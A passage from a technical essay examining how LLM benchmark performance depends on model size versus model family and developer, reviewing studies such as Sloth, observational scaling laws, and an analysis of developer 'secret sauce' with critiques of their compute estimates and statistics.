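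The evidence is much weaker for interactive tests, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used only single-turn questions. The nearest comparison is the PLAYPEN experiment, where imitation training narrowed the 70B Llama model's lead over the 8B model on the games in the training data but widened it on unseen games. Both models came from one family, so the result is not direct evidence about differences between developers, but it shows that training models on the same games doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between them on new ones.

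A better test would take several models of the same size from different families, train each on the same game transcripts, and compare them on unfamiliar games. This would be expensive, since fine-tuning in the study of 56 models took about 10,000 Nvidia H100 GPU hours. The 2024 preprint of *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* also warns that suitable practice data may be costly or unavailable for many tasks. Without such a test, part of a family's lead in dialogue games could still reflect familiarity with games of that type.

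### Ten models from two families

Mixing families also makes a trend look more certain than it is. If one model scores higher than its size would suggest, others in its family probably do too, but ordinary confidence intervals are calculated as if the models were independent.

For an average score, a standard formula shows how much information is lost:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If n models come from families of m models each, they carry as much information about the average as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent models, where ρ is the correlation between members of a family after allowing for size. For example, ten models from two families of five, with a correlation of 0.8, are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 2.4, independent models. With a correlation of 1, they are equivalent to two.

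Five sizes from one family can give a good estimate of that family's slope of performance against size, because an advantage shared by all five does not affect the differences between them. But two families provide only two examples of how performance changes with size within a family. They also provide only one comparison between families, and that single difference could entirely account for a steep or flat slope when the two are pooled.

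In V-GameGym, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the games each pair of models solved by dividing the number solved by both models by the number solved by at least one. They then grouped the models whose solved games overlapped most. The Qwen3 models tended to group together, as did the DeepSeek models, so members of a family often succeeded and failed on the same games.

Some groups contained models of similar size from different families. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that size also determines which games a model can solve. But the similarity measure may partly explain this grouping. If one model solves 1,000 games and another solves 100, their similarity cannot exceed 0.1, even if the first solves every game the second does. Models with similar totals can have a much higher similarity, and models of similar size often have similar totals.

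One remedy is to use clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within groups. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains them for grouped test questions, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues applied them to model families. A group whose scores are perfectly correlated counts as one observation, while uncorrelated scores give the ordinary standard error. The method works poorly with only a few groups, so it could not fix a study of two families. Another remedy is a regression with terms for each family, as in *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), which warns that confidence intervals are too narrow without these terms.

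Whether model size appears to matter can depend on how the analysis treats repeated runs of the same model. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compared 17 models on a measure of how observable they are, with several runs for each model. The effect of size was clear when the analysis treated the runs as independent (p ≈ 0.001), but not significant when it allowed for correlation between runs of the same model (p = 0.285). The study attributes 56.8% of the variance to family, but three of its families contributed only one case each, which inflates that share.

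### Checking the trend inside families

A cross-family correlation is more convincing if the same pattern also appears within families. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) checked for this in *Saying, Not Knowing*, a study of compressed models. They tested how well 27 models from 13 families, with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters, could define 429 rare English words. They compared each model's accuracy before and after compression, usually to about 2.6 bits per weight.

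Across the 23 models that still worked at that level, larger ones kept more of their definitions, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between parameter count and the change in accuracy. The correlation for token vocabulary size was only 0.12. Singh and colleagues point out that the first correlation mixes size with differences in training data, post-training and the source of the compressed files. They therefore compared the smallest and largest models in six families, each with a single tokenizer and file source.

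| Family | Smallest model | Definitions lost | Largest model | Definitions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 61.1% | 3B | 14.1% |
| LFM2 | 0.7B | 41.8% | 8B | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 20.3% | 7B | 3.6% |
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 9.4% | 9B | 1.8% |
| Ministral 3 | 3B | 2.3% | 14B | 2.4% |
| Granite 4.0 | 0.35B | 60.2% (at 3 bits) | 7B | No significant loss |

The larger model lost less in five of the six families, and in the sixth the two were almost equal. This within-family pattern is better evidence about size than the correlation of 0.72, because it can't be produced by a generally weak developer that has only small models. But with only six families, the larger model would lose less in at least five of them about 11% of the time even if size had no effect. The stronger evidence for an effect is how large some of the differences are, such as 61% against 14% in Llama 3.2.

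Comparing only the smallest and largest models in a family also hides irregularities. In Qwen2.5, the 1.5B model lost 66.6% of its definitions, far more than the 0.5B model, and the 3B model stopped producing usable text. In the LFM2 and Granite families, only the largest models use a mixture-of-experts architecture, so architecture changes along with size. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they could not determine how much data or compute each model had received.

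Comparisons within a family can also fail to confirm a trend. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026), a study related to mental health, measured how far each model's written formulations differed from the consensus of a group of 16. Larger models were sometimes closer to the consensus than smaller ones in the same family and sometimes further away. Members of the same family tended to resemble each other, but this finding rested on only five pairs. Neither size nor family reliably predicted a model's distance from the consensus.

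## How can the effect of size be separated from the effect of family?

The obvious repair for a distorted pooled slope is to give each family its own intercept:

log-odds = family intercept + slope × log₁₀(size)

The slope then depends only on comparisons between models in the same family. For the two invented families in the previous section, this equation recovers the true slope of 0.5 whichever sizes the developers release.

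Real data make this harder because there are many benchmarks and few models per family. A separate intercept and slope for each of 30 families on each of 12 benchmarks would require 720 coefficients, and a family with only one model size provides no information about its slope. Researchers reduce the number of coefficients by replacing the benchmarks with a few underlying skills and by making families share some coefficients. Their statistical models differ mainly in which coefficients can still vary between families.

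### A slope and an intercept for each family

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto let both coefficients vary. They collected scores on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, for 77 base models from 21 families. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, then the sum that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The first is a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasises maths and code, and the third mainly reflects programming.

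These three numbers, S, stand in for a model's capabilities. For a model from family f with training compute C, the equations are:

S = r_f × log C + v_f

log-odds of success on a new task = β · S + α

Within each family f, capability starts at the level v_f and rises with compute at the rate r_f. The weights β and the constant α vary by task but are the same for every family. Two models with the same capabilities therefore get the same prediction on a given task, even if they come from different families.

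Within each family, the largest component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9. This is weaker evidence of a linear relationship than it seems, because most families have only a few sizes. For example, scores of 0, 1 and 4 for three equally spaced models are far from a straight line but still give an R² of 0.92.

Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B and predicting the results of 30 models with more. They used four tasks that others had called "emergent" because scores seemed to jump at large sizes, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. The capability measures predicted these scores much better than compute did. They also published their formulas in May 2024 and later checked them against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions were again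 accurate.

They made similar predictions for AgentBench, a collection of tasks in which a model acts over many rounds. They accurately predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 from weaker models, and the predictions depended heavily on the programming benchmark HumanEval. But those were the only two models in the test set, and a second agent benchmark had only one.

None of these forecasts separates size from family, because they start from the new model's own benchmark scores and use only the task equation, not the one that contains compute and family. They therefore work for GPT-4, whose compute is not public. Their success shows that static scores can help predict performance on agent tasks, but this may not hold for every interactive test. In the comparison by Momentè and colleagues, Qwen beat Llama on both static benchmarks at both sizes but had a lower average in the games. Any formula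 with positive weights on those two benchmarks would have wrongly ranked Qwen above Llama.

### Shared slopes and a family intercept

*Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) aims to predict a large model's performance before it is trained, using results from only one smaller model in the same family. A slope can't be estimated from one model, so the method assumes that all families share the same slopes and differ only in their intercepts.

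It first calculates each skill from the parameter count N and the training tokens D:

skill = family intercept + b₁ log N + b₂ log D + b₃ (log N × log D)

The coefficients b₁, b₂ and b₃ differ between skills but not between families. The last term is an interaction, so the benefit of a larger model can depend on how much data it was trained on. If b₁ and b₂ are equal and b₃ is zero, only the product of N and D matters, which is the same as using compute alone. The family intercept captures everything else that members of a family share, such as data quality and post-training.

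The second step forms a weighted sum of the skills for each benchmark, plus a constant for the benchmark's difficulty:

x = w₁ × skill 1 + w₂ × skill 2 + w₃ × skill 3 + constant

The third step converts x into a score with the same kind of S-curve as Kearns's version of Owen's law, which levels off at the guessing rate. The more flexible version replaces this S-curve with a small neural network whose output can only rise as x rises. The shared skills reduce the number of coefficients because each family needs three intercepts in total instead of one per benchmark. With 30 families and 12 benchmarks, the version with the fixed curve has 159 coefficients, compared with 396 for a compute law with a separate family intercept on each benchmark.

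The data covered 30 families (53 if base and instruction-tuned models count separately) and the 12 benchmarks from the two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard. To test the method, the researchers left out all but the smallest model in a family and predicted the scores of the larger ones. Sloth's average errors were often lower than those of the compute laws, and similar to or lower than those of a version that used size and tokens but no shared skills.

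The gain from each ingredient is easiest to see within one family. The next table gives the average errors on the older leaderboard's six benchmarks for Yi 1.5, which has models with 6, 9 and 34 billion parameters. The methods based on components or skills each use three of these.

| Predictor | Family intercept? | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | No | 11.0 |
| Compute | Yes | 2.3 |
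| Principal components predicted from compute | Yes | 3.9 |
| Size and tokens, each benchmark separately | Yes | 1.8 |
| Sloth | No | 6.1 |
| Sloth | Yes | 1.7 |

Most of the improvement for Yi 1.5 comes from the family intercept, which reduces the error of the compute law from 11.0 points to 2.3. Replacing compute with size and tokens and adding shared skills reduces it by only another 0.6 points. In another family, however, the intercept raised Sloth's error from 1.5 points to 7.6. The intercept is estimated from a single small model, and if that model scores near chance, its scores are little help in predicting how well larger models in the family will perform.

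### Which skills depend on size?

Maia Polo and colleagues named the three skills after the benchmarks with the largest weights. "Knowledge", which covers ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande, followed size and training tokens most closely. "Reasoning", which includes the maths tests and BIG-Bench Hard, depended mainly on size and only slightly on tokens. Instruction tuning could raise or lower "Reasoning".

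The pattern was different for "instruction following", measured by IFEval. It rose with size and tokens, but instruction tuning raised it in every family the researchers plotted, and by much more than size and tokens did. A family intercept is therefore especially important for this skill. The skill labels are the researchers' interpretation, though, and "instruction following" no longer fits when the model has four skills instead of three.

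For AgentBench, the researchers had to drop the family intercept to avoid overfitting, which happens when a statistical model has so many coefficients that it fits noise in the data. They predicted the score of only one model, Llama 2 70B Chat. Without family intercepts, Sloth assigns the same skills to any two models with equal size and training tokens. It would therefore predict the same score for all four chat models built on Llama 2 70B in the study by Bhavsar and colleagues, although their clemscores were very different. So Sloth provides evidence about family differences on static benchmarks, but its AgentBench test cannot measure those differences on agent tasks.

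### How large are family differences compared with size?

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* is by Cai, Cui and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Sloth. It keeps Sloth's equation for skills but treats the family intercepts as random draws from a normal distribution. This lets researchers estimate how much families typically differ and whether families strong in one skill tend to be strong in others. The framework also models the scatter of scores around their predicted values, so it can give a range for each prediction.

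The data included 285 models from 170 families, with each tuned version counted as its own family. A standard criterion that weighs fit against complexity favoured four skills, and the researchers tied each skill to one benchmark: MATH, IFEval, HellaSwag or BIG-Bench Hard.

They fixed the standard deviation of the family intercepts at 1 for each skill, so the slopes measure the effects of size and data in units of the typical difference between families. Multiplying the published coefficients by 2.303, the natural logarithm of 10, gives the gain from a tenfold increase. The table shows these gains with their standard errors. The last column gives the chance that, of two models from randomly chosen families trained on the same number of tokens, the one with ten times as many parameters has the higher skill.

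| Skill (benchmark) | Gain from 10 × parameters | Gain from 10 × tokens | Chance the larger model is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH) | 0.99 (0.12) | 1.78 (0.20) | 76% |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 0.44 (0.13) | 0.75 (0.20) | 62% |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 1.93 (0.15) | 0.88 (0.18) | 91% |
| Logic and language (BIG-Bench Hard) | 1.51 (0.25) | 1.02 (0.35) | 86% |

A tenfold increase in parameters raises common sense by almost two standard deviations of the differences between model families, but raises instruction following by less than half of one. A model ten times larger than another therefore probably has more common sense, but its size is a poor guide to whether it follows instructions better. Interactive games usually require a model to keep to a format for many turns, so family may matter more in them than on knowledge tests, though the framework includes no interactive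 data.

Because of the interaction term, the figures for parameters apply to models trained on one trillion tokens, and the figures for tokens apply to models with one billion parameters. At ten trillion tokens, the gain in instruction following from a tenfold increase in parameters rises to 1.25, and the larger model's chance of being better rises to about 81%. For maths and BIG-Bench Hard, the interaction is too small to distinguish from zero.

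Cai and colleagues also calculated 95% prediction intervals for large models such as Qwen2 72B and Llama 3 70B, using smaller models from the same families. Nearly all the observed scores fell inside the intervals. The intervals were narrow for most benchmarks but wide for GPQA and MuSR, where scores do not follow parameter count closely. Most of the width came from scatter in the scores, so estimating the coefficients more precisely would not narrow the intervals much.

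### What a random family effect assumes

Unlike Sloth, a model with random family intercepts assumes that a family's advantage is unrelated to the sizes and token counts of its models. If developers with better data also build larger models, this assumption is false, and the estimated slope for size includes part of their advantage. In the invented example with a true slope of 0.5 and a pooled slope of 1.0, a random-effects estimate would fall between the two.

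The risk is considerable here because the 285 models come from 170 families, an average of only 1.7 per family. A family with one model provides no information about the gain from size within a family, but it still influences the random-effects slope through comparisons with other families. Sloth gives each family a free intercept, so its slopes depend only on differences within families. Fitting both versions to the same data would be a simple check. If the slopes differed noticeably, the random-effects version would probably be mixing the effect of size with the effect of family.

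The effect of training tokens is harder to isolate. If every model in a family trained on the same number of tokens, as in Yi 1.5 and Llama 3, the family intercept absorbs the effect of data, which can then be estimated only from families whose token counts vary between members. A random-effects model can also compare families that used different amounts of data, but the families with the most data tend to be newer and may be better for other reasons.

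This may explain why the two studies reach opposite conclusions about how to divide a compute budget between model size and training tokens. For about 3.3 × 10²² operations, Sloth's slopes imply that the best model for "knowledge" has 0.37 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. For about twice that budget, the framework's best model for common sense, a skill that covers largely the same benchmarks, has 71 billion parameters and only 0.15 trillion tokens. Both models lie at the edge of the range that the researchers allowed. The results also differ for maths, which depends more on size in Sloth and more on tokens in the framework. The slopes for size and tokens are evidently not yet reliable enough to use separately for planning.

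### Does a general factor measure ability or size?

Scores on many benchmarks may depend on a few skills, or even on a single general ability. In 2023, David Ilić reported that a single factor explained 85% of the variation in scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard and GLUE, an older set of language tests. The same year, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 models. The most important factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count, so size accounted for about half of its variance.

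Kearns argues that the main factor behind models' benchmark scores mostly reflects size. He applied factor analysis, which is similar to principal component analysis but allows for a separate error in each test, to the scores of 4,395 models on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and parameter count explained 47% of the differences between models on this factor.

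His alternative, the structured capabilities model, includes size explicitly:

capability = weight × log N + remainder

transformed task score = weighted sum of capabilities + task error

The transformation is close to log-odds, with a correction for guessing. The remainder accounts for differences in capability between models of the same size, and the task error accounts for quirks such as an unusual answer format. In this statistical model, the dominant factor splits into three factors that explain 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variation. They roughly correspond to simple parsing and counting, reasoning and word sense, and keeping track of a changing situation.

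Including size improved the fit by two criteria that penalise extra coefficients. The AIC, for which lower is better, fell from 222,038 to 218,743, and the BIC fell by about the same amount. Three other measures became slightly worse, including the typical error in reproducing the correlations between tasks, which rose from 0.011 to 0.014. Both versions fit well by the usual standards, so the choice depends on which criterion one prefers.

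But the change of scale, not the inclusion of size, evidently split the dominant factor. Kearns also fitted a version with transformed scores and no size term, and its three main factors had almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%). His conclusion that the general factor is an illusion created by size is therefore too strong. A 47% share also leaves more than half of the factor unexplained, and it could reflect training tokens, data quality or tuning.

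One dimension still accounts for much of the variance in task scores after adjusting for size, as the leftover correlations between tasks suggested. Before the adjustment, the largest dimension accounted for about 62% of the total variance (an eigenvalue of 11.70 out of 19). Removing the part of each score that parameter count predicted lowered this figure to 49%. The remaining dimension could reflect a general ability, or simply an advantage that helps on all 19 tasks, such as more practice with multiple-choice questions.

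Only Kearns's model and the principal-component method of Ruan and colleagues predicted the top fifth of scores on each task better than parameter count did. Kearns's model had the lower error on 12 of the 19 tasks and a lower average error (1.16 against 1.47), but one task, Temporal Sequences, accounts for 70% of the gap between the averages. Without that task, the averages are 0.89 and 0.99. Kearns's significance test gave p = 0.64. A paired test, which compares the two errors task by task and suits these data better, gives about 0.18, so the difference may well be due to chance.

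The structured capabilities model also has no term for family. If a developer's models are all better than their size suggests, the analysis treats that shared advantage as unexplained variation in each model separately. It treats the 4,395 models as independent, although the leaderboard's entries had only 64 distinct architectures and many were probably versions of the same base models. The analysis can show how much of the variation in a capability is associated with parameter count, but not how much of the remaining variation is associated with family.

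### How many sizes does it take to check a slope?

Sloth and the latent variable framework both assume that every family gains equally from size, apart from differences that the number of training tokens can explain. Their results depend on this assumption, and most families have too few sizes to test it. Estimating how much a family gains from size takes at least two sizes, and telling a real trend from chance takes at least three, because a line always passes exactly through two points and leaves no scatter to compare the trend with.

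The range of sizes in a family matters as much as the number of sizes. Suppose each model's score typically deviates from its family's line by 0.2 in log-odds, or about 5 percentage points for scores near 50%. The table shows how precisely each family's slope could then be estimated. The last column gives the smallest difference in slope that a comparison of two such families would detect 80% of the time at the 5% significance level, assuming the amount of scatter is known.

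| Sizes in the family | Standard error of the slope | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 6B, 9B, 34B (as in Yi 1.5) | 0.36 | 1.4 |
| 7B, 13B, 70B (as in Llama 2) | 0.27 | 1.1 |
| 1B, 10B, 100B | 0.14 | 0.6 |
| Eight sizes from 70M to 12B (as in Pythia) | 0.10 | 0.4 |

If the average slope is 0.5, the slopes of two families like Yi 1.5 would have to differ by almost three times that much for the test to detect it. Even with two families like Pythia, the test would detect only a very large difference. Comparing groups of families, such as base models and tuned models, works better. If each family had models at 1B, 10B and 100B, about five families in each group would be enough to detect a difference of 0.25.

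Forecasting from a separate slope for each family is also risky. Extending a line from Yi's 6B and 9B models to 34B magnifies any errors in the two scores. If each score is typically off by one point, the forecast is typically off by about 5.4 points.

Maia Polo and colleagues saw this problem when they fitted the compute laws to two small models per family and let each family have its own slope. The average error for Yi 1.5 on the older leaderboard was 6.5 points, compared with 1.8 for the method that used size and tokens with slopes shared across families. For a second family, the compute law with its own slope was off by 20 points, compared with 7 for the shared-slope method. For a third, the version with principal components was off by as much as 46 points, compared with 6 for the shared-slope method.

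These results support using a shared slope for prediction, but they don't show that the slopes are equal. Even a wrong shared slope can forecast better than a slope estimated from only two small models. If the shared slope were wrong by 0.2 per tenfold increase in size, the forecast for Yi's 34B model would shift by only about 0.13 in log-odds, whereas a slope estimated from the two small models would give a typical error of about 1.1 with the scatter assumed in the table.

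### What goes wrong if slopes differ

A shared slope does more harm when the question is which family is better, or when the forecast goes far beyond the known sizes. Suppose family A gains 0.3 in log-odds per tenfold increase in size, family B gains 0.7, and they are level at 10 billion parameters. A then leads by 0.4 at 1 billion, and B leads by 0.4 at 100 billion. If both families have models at all three sizes, fitting a shared slope gives a slope of 0.5 and no difference between the families. A forecast that applies this slope to B's 1B model underestimates B's 100B model by 0.4, or about 10 percentage points when scores are near 50%.

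Some evidence suggests that the slope of score against size differs between families. In the Sloth data, scores on MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard hardly rose with size in Pythia but rose steeply in Qwen2. Maia Polo and colleagues attribute this to Pythia's small training set, which is partly why they included the interaction between size and training tokens. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Pythia's flat trend on MMLU disappeared after training on similar questions. The effect that the interaction attributes to training tokens may therefore come from differences in preparation for the test.

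Post-training can also change a slope. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the larger Pythia models gained more from the same fine-tuning than the smallest one did. A separate intercept for tuned models cannot represent this, because it adds the same amount at every size. Assuming a shared slope is therefore probably less safe for dialogue than for multiple-choice questions.

A standard compromise is to treat each family's slope, like its intercept, as a random draw from a distribution. The slope estimate for a family with many sizes then depends mostly on that family's own results, while the estimate for a family with only two sizes stays close to the average across families. Cai and colleagues leave slopes that vary between families to future work and suggest that base and tuned models may gain differently from size. Fitting such a model to dialogue games would require results from several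 families, each with at least three widely spaced sizes and the same post-training at every size.

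## How much of the difference comes from compute and how much from the developer?

One way to compare scale with a developer's advantage is to estimate how much extra training compute would produce the same gain. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) did this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used MMLU-Pro scores, rescaled so that random guessing earns zero and then converted to log-odds. Most scores came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and the closed models' scores came from other public sources.

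They fitted one equation to all the models:

log-odds = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

- Compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Fine-tuned models mostly get the token count of their base model.
- The period effect is the average lead of later models at equal compute, which the researchers interpret as progress shared by the whole field. They divide the 30 months into three periods.
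- The developer effect is a constant advantage for each of ten major developers, including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team. All other developers fall into three groups according to how much compute their models typically use.
- The remainder belongs to the individual model. It covers fine-tuning, specialisation, luck and any change in a developer's methods over time.

### Dividing the explained variance

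Compute and developer overlap because some developers train much larger models than others. The variance each factor explains therefore depends on which one enters the equation first. Suppose compute alone explains 40% of the variance, developer alone 30%, and the two together 50%. Compute adds 40 points if it enters first and 20 if it enters second, while developer adds 30 or 10. A Shapley decomposition averages over both orders, which gives 30% for compute and 20% for developer. This splits the 20 points of overlap equally by rule, so it doesn't show which factor caused them.

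Mertens and colleagues applied this method to four samples. For each sample, the table shows the share of variance the equation explained and the gain from a tenfold increase in compute.

| Sample | Models | Explained | Unexplained | Gain in log-odds from 10 × compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 809 | 53% | 47% | 0.79 |
| Major developers | 122 | 64% | 36% | 0.89 |
| Major developers, smaller half | 61 | 68% | 32% | 1.10 |
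| Major developers, larger half | 61 | 61% | 39% | 0.47 |

Compute explained 32% of the variance among all models and 45% among those from major developers. Depending on the sample, the developer explained 14–34% and the release period 3–10%. After subtracting compute's share, developer and period together account for only about 20% in the all-model and major-developer samples, so the 34% must come from one of the half-samples. Compute varies less within each half, so it can explain less of the variance.

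Chance also inflates the developer's share in the half-samples. With six to nine developer terms and only 61 models, random developer labels would explain about 10–15% of the variance. They would explain less than 2% in the full sample, so the developer effect of roughly 14–18% found there is more credible.

The largest share of the difference in the full sample, 47%, is not explained by compute, developer or release period. One reason is that 770 of the leaderboard entries come from 211 base models. Fine-tuned versions of the same base model have nearly the same compute in these data, so any difference between two versions by the same developer is counted as unexplained, apart from the effect of release date.

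### Developer effects as compute factors

Dividing an effect by the slope converts it into a compute factor:

compute factor = 10^(effect / 0.789)

Microsoft's effect of 1.407 means that a small developer would need about 60 times as much compute to reach the same score. Across the ten companies, this factor ranges from 2.3 for DeepSeek to 61 for Nvidia, so DeepSeek would need about 27 times as much compute as Nvidia to reach the same score.

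The next table applies several such factors to a model that scores 30%.

| Advantage | Compute factor | Gain in log-odds | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared progress, first to last period | 7.5 | 0.69 | 46% |
| Tenfold compute | 10 | 0.79 | 49% |
| Nvidia over DeepSeek | 27 | 1.13 | 57% |
| Efficient over inefficient model from the same developer | 41 | 1.27 | 60% |
| Growth in compute at the frontier | 5,000 | 2.92 | 89% |

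The 41-fold figure compares models at the 90th and 10th percentiles of efficiency among the ten major developers, after adjusting for developer and release period. Efficiency thus differs more within a company than between Nvidia and DeepSeek.

Compute factors are much less precise than they look, because the slope appears in the exponent. The slope's standard error is 0.192, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.41 to 1.17. The gap of 1.27 in log-odds would correspond to a 12-fold difference in compute at the upper end of that interval and more than 1,000-fold at the lower end.

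The estimates for the leading closed developers are especially weak. OpenAI's effect is 0.805 with a standard error of 0.692, which is consistent with a compute factor anywhere from 0.2 to about 550. The published errors also tend to be too small. The researchers clustered them by developer, but each major developer has its own term, which fits that developer's average exactly. The errors therefore don't account for the chance that a company's few models in the data are unusually good or bad, so Nvidia's error of 0.070 is not good evidence that its estimate is precise.

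### Most of the frontier gain, a third of the variance

At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. The 32% figure concerns differences among 809 models of all sizes. If a developer releases ten models with equal compute, compute explains none of the differences between them, however much it contributed to every score. The frontier analysis compares the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, GPT-4.5. The researchers estimate that the compute used for these two models differs by a factor of 5,000, so a developer's advantage of ten- or even fifty-fold is small by comparison.

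They also compared Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which have similar scores but used very different amounts of compute. The table breaks down both changes in log-odds.

| Source of the change | Llama 2 70B (30.2%) to GPT-4.5 (84.6%) | Flan-UL2 (16.6%) to Minitron 4B (18.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
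| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Growth in compute alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose. GPT-4.5 scored lower relative to its compute than OpenAI's other models, which offset the gains from shared progress and from the change of developer.

These changes are easier to interpret than the published shares of performance attributed to compute, which are 77% for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5. Those shares depend on the baseline from which compute is measured. The regression coefficients reproduce both figures with a baseline of about 10¹⁸ operations, but a baseline of 10²³ would reduce the shares for the same models to about 34% and 78%.

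The estimate also depends on which slope is used. Among the larger models from major developers, ten times the compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds of the score. At that rate, 5,000 times the compute would raise a score of 30% to 71% rather than 89%, and would account for about two-thirds of the frontier gain.

### Did the largest models really use that much compute?

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's size. Mertens and colleagues took estimates for 16 models, most of them closed, from the website LifeArchitect.ai, whose *Models Table* lists GPT-4.5 at 4.5 trillion parameters. The site's author, Alan D. Thompson (2026), says that an entry of 2 trillion means roughly 1 to 3 trillion. He infers sizes from prices, available hardware and jumps in benchmark scores, including MMLU-Pro. Using such an estimate to explain MMLU-Pro scores is circular, because a high score can lead to a high estimate.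 The method has had successes, though. Thompson put Grok-3 at 3 trillion parameters months before the head of its developer, xAI, confirmed that figure.

GPT-4.5 is the most important case, and the estimate of 10^27.6 (4 × 10²⁷) operations is probably too high. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a low-precision estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ but also suggests that GPT-4.5 may be on the same scale as Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶. The 6.4 × 10²⁵ estimate is also circular because it comes from benchmark scores.

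Hardware provides a more independent check. In its analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimates that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ standard 16-bit operations per second, so even 100,000 chips running at full speed for 165 days would perform only about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations. Real runs achieve perhaps 40% of full speed, which would reduce the total to about 6 × 10²⁶.

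To address this concern, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates. The best recent model was then DeepSeek V3, at 73.2%, and compute still made the largest contribution (+1.5). But their breakdown contains an error, since it gives a total gain of 2.5 when the two scores are only 1.8 apart in log-odds and its components add up to 1.2.

A more serious problem is the paper's compute figure for DeepSeek V3, a mixture-of-experts model. The figure, 10^25.8 operations, matches a calculation from the model's total parameters, but only the active parameters determine how much computation training takes. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts DeepSeek-R1, which was built from V3, at 37 billion active parameters and 4 × 10²⁴ operations, about one-sixteenth of the paper's figure for V3.

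The table shows how much of the frontier gain compute would explain under each estimate, with the slope fixed at 0.79.

| Latest model and its compute | Growth since Llama 2 70B | Gain from compute | Share of the actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, 4 × 10²⁷ | 5,000-fold | 2.9 | 115% |
| GPT-4.5, 4.6 × 10²⁶ (Grok-3's scale) | 580-fold | 2.2 | 86% |
| GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 80-fold | 1.5 | 59% |
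| DeepSeek V3, 6.3 × 10²⁵ (total parameters) | 80-fold | 1.5 | 81% |
| DeepSeek V3, 4 × 10²⁴ (active parameters) | 5-fold | 0.6 | 30% |

Compute remains the main factor for GPT-4.5 under any of these estimates, but not for DeepSeek V3 once the calculation uses active parameters. A full correction would recalculate compute for every mixture-of-experts model and refit the slope. The slope might become steeper, which would restore some of compute's share. The correction would probably also raise DeepSeek's compute factor well above 2.3. The finding that scale dominates the frontier is plausible for the largest closed models, but the analysis of open models does not independently confirm it.

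### Smaller models and hidden teachers

Below the frontier, the developer matters more. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell about 50-fold, from 10^23.1 operations for Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. When smaller developers are included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues attribute the 50-fold reduction about equally to shared progress and Nvidia's own methods.

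But Nvidia made Minitron 4B by removing parts of its 15-billion-parameter model Nemotron-4 and training what remained to imitate the original on about 94 billion tokens. The compute figure covers only this retraining. Training Nemotron-4 itself on 8 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²³ operations, almost six times as many as Flan-UL2. Someone who already has a large model can make a small one with little additional computation, but the 50-fold reduction does not show that anyone could build such a model from scratch with that little compute.

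The developer effects may also include uncounted compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that estimates of training compute usually leave out the larger model used for distillation or synthetic data, so its contribution looks like efficiency. It cites Microsoft's Phi models as a good example of gains from synthetic data. Nvidia and Microsoft have the two highest developer effects in the regression, so part of their apparent advantage may be compute that the data do not count.

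Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, with 785 models. Compute's share of frontier performance was 75% in the first period and 73% in the last. Shared progress amounted to a factor of 11 instead of 7.5, and the spread within developers grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. Some companies probably trained specifically for mathematics. Distillation may also contribute, since *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that training Qwen2.5 models on DeepSeek-R1's output reduced the compute needed several-fold on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH.

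### Developer, family and size

The developer is a rough proxy for the model family. Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 share Meta's constant in the regression, so an improvement between generations becomes part of the period effect or the remainder. Grouping models by generation would probably move part of the 47% from the remainder to the family, but it could not capture differences between tuned versions of the same base model.

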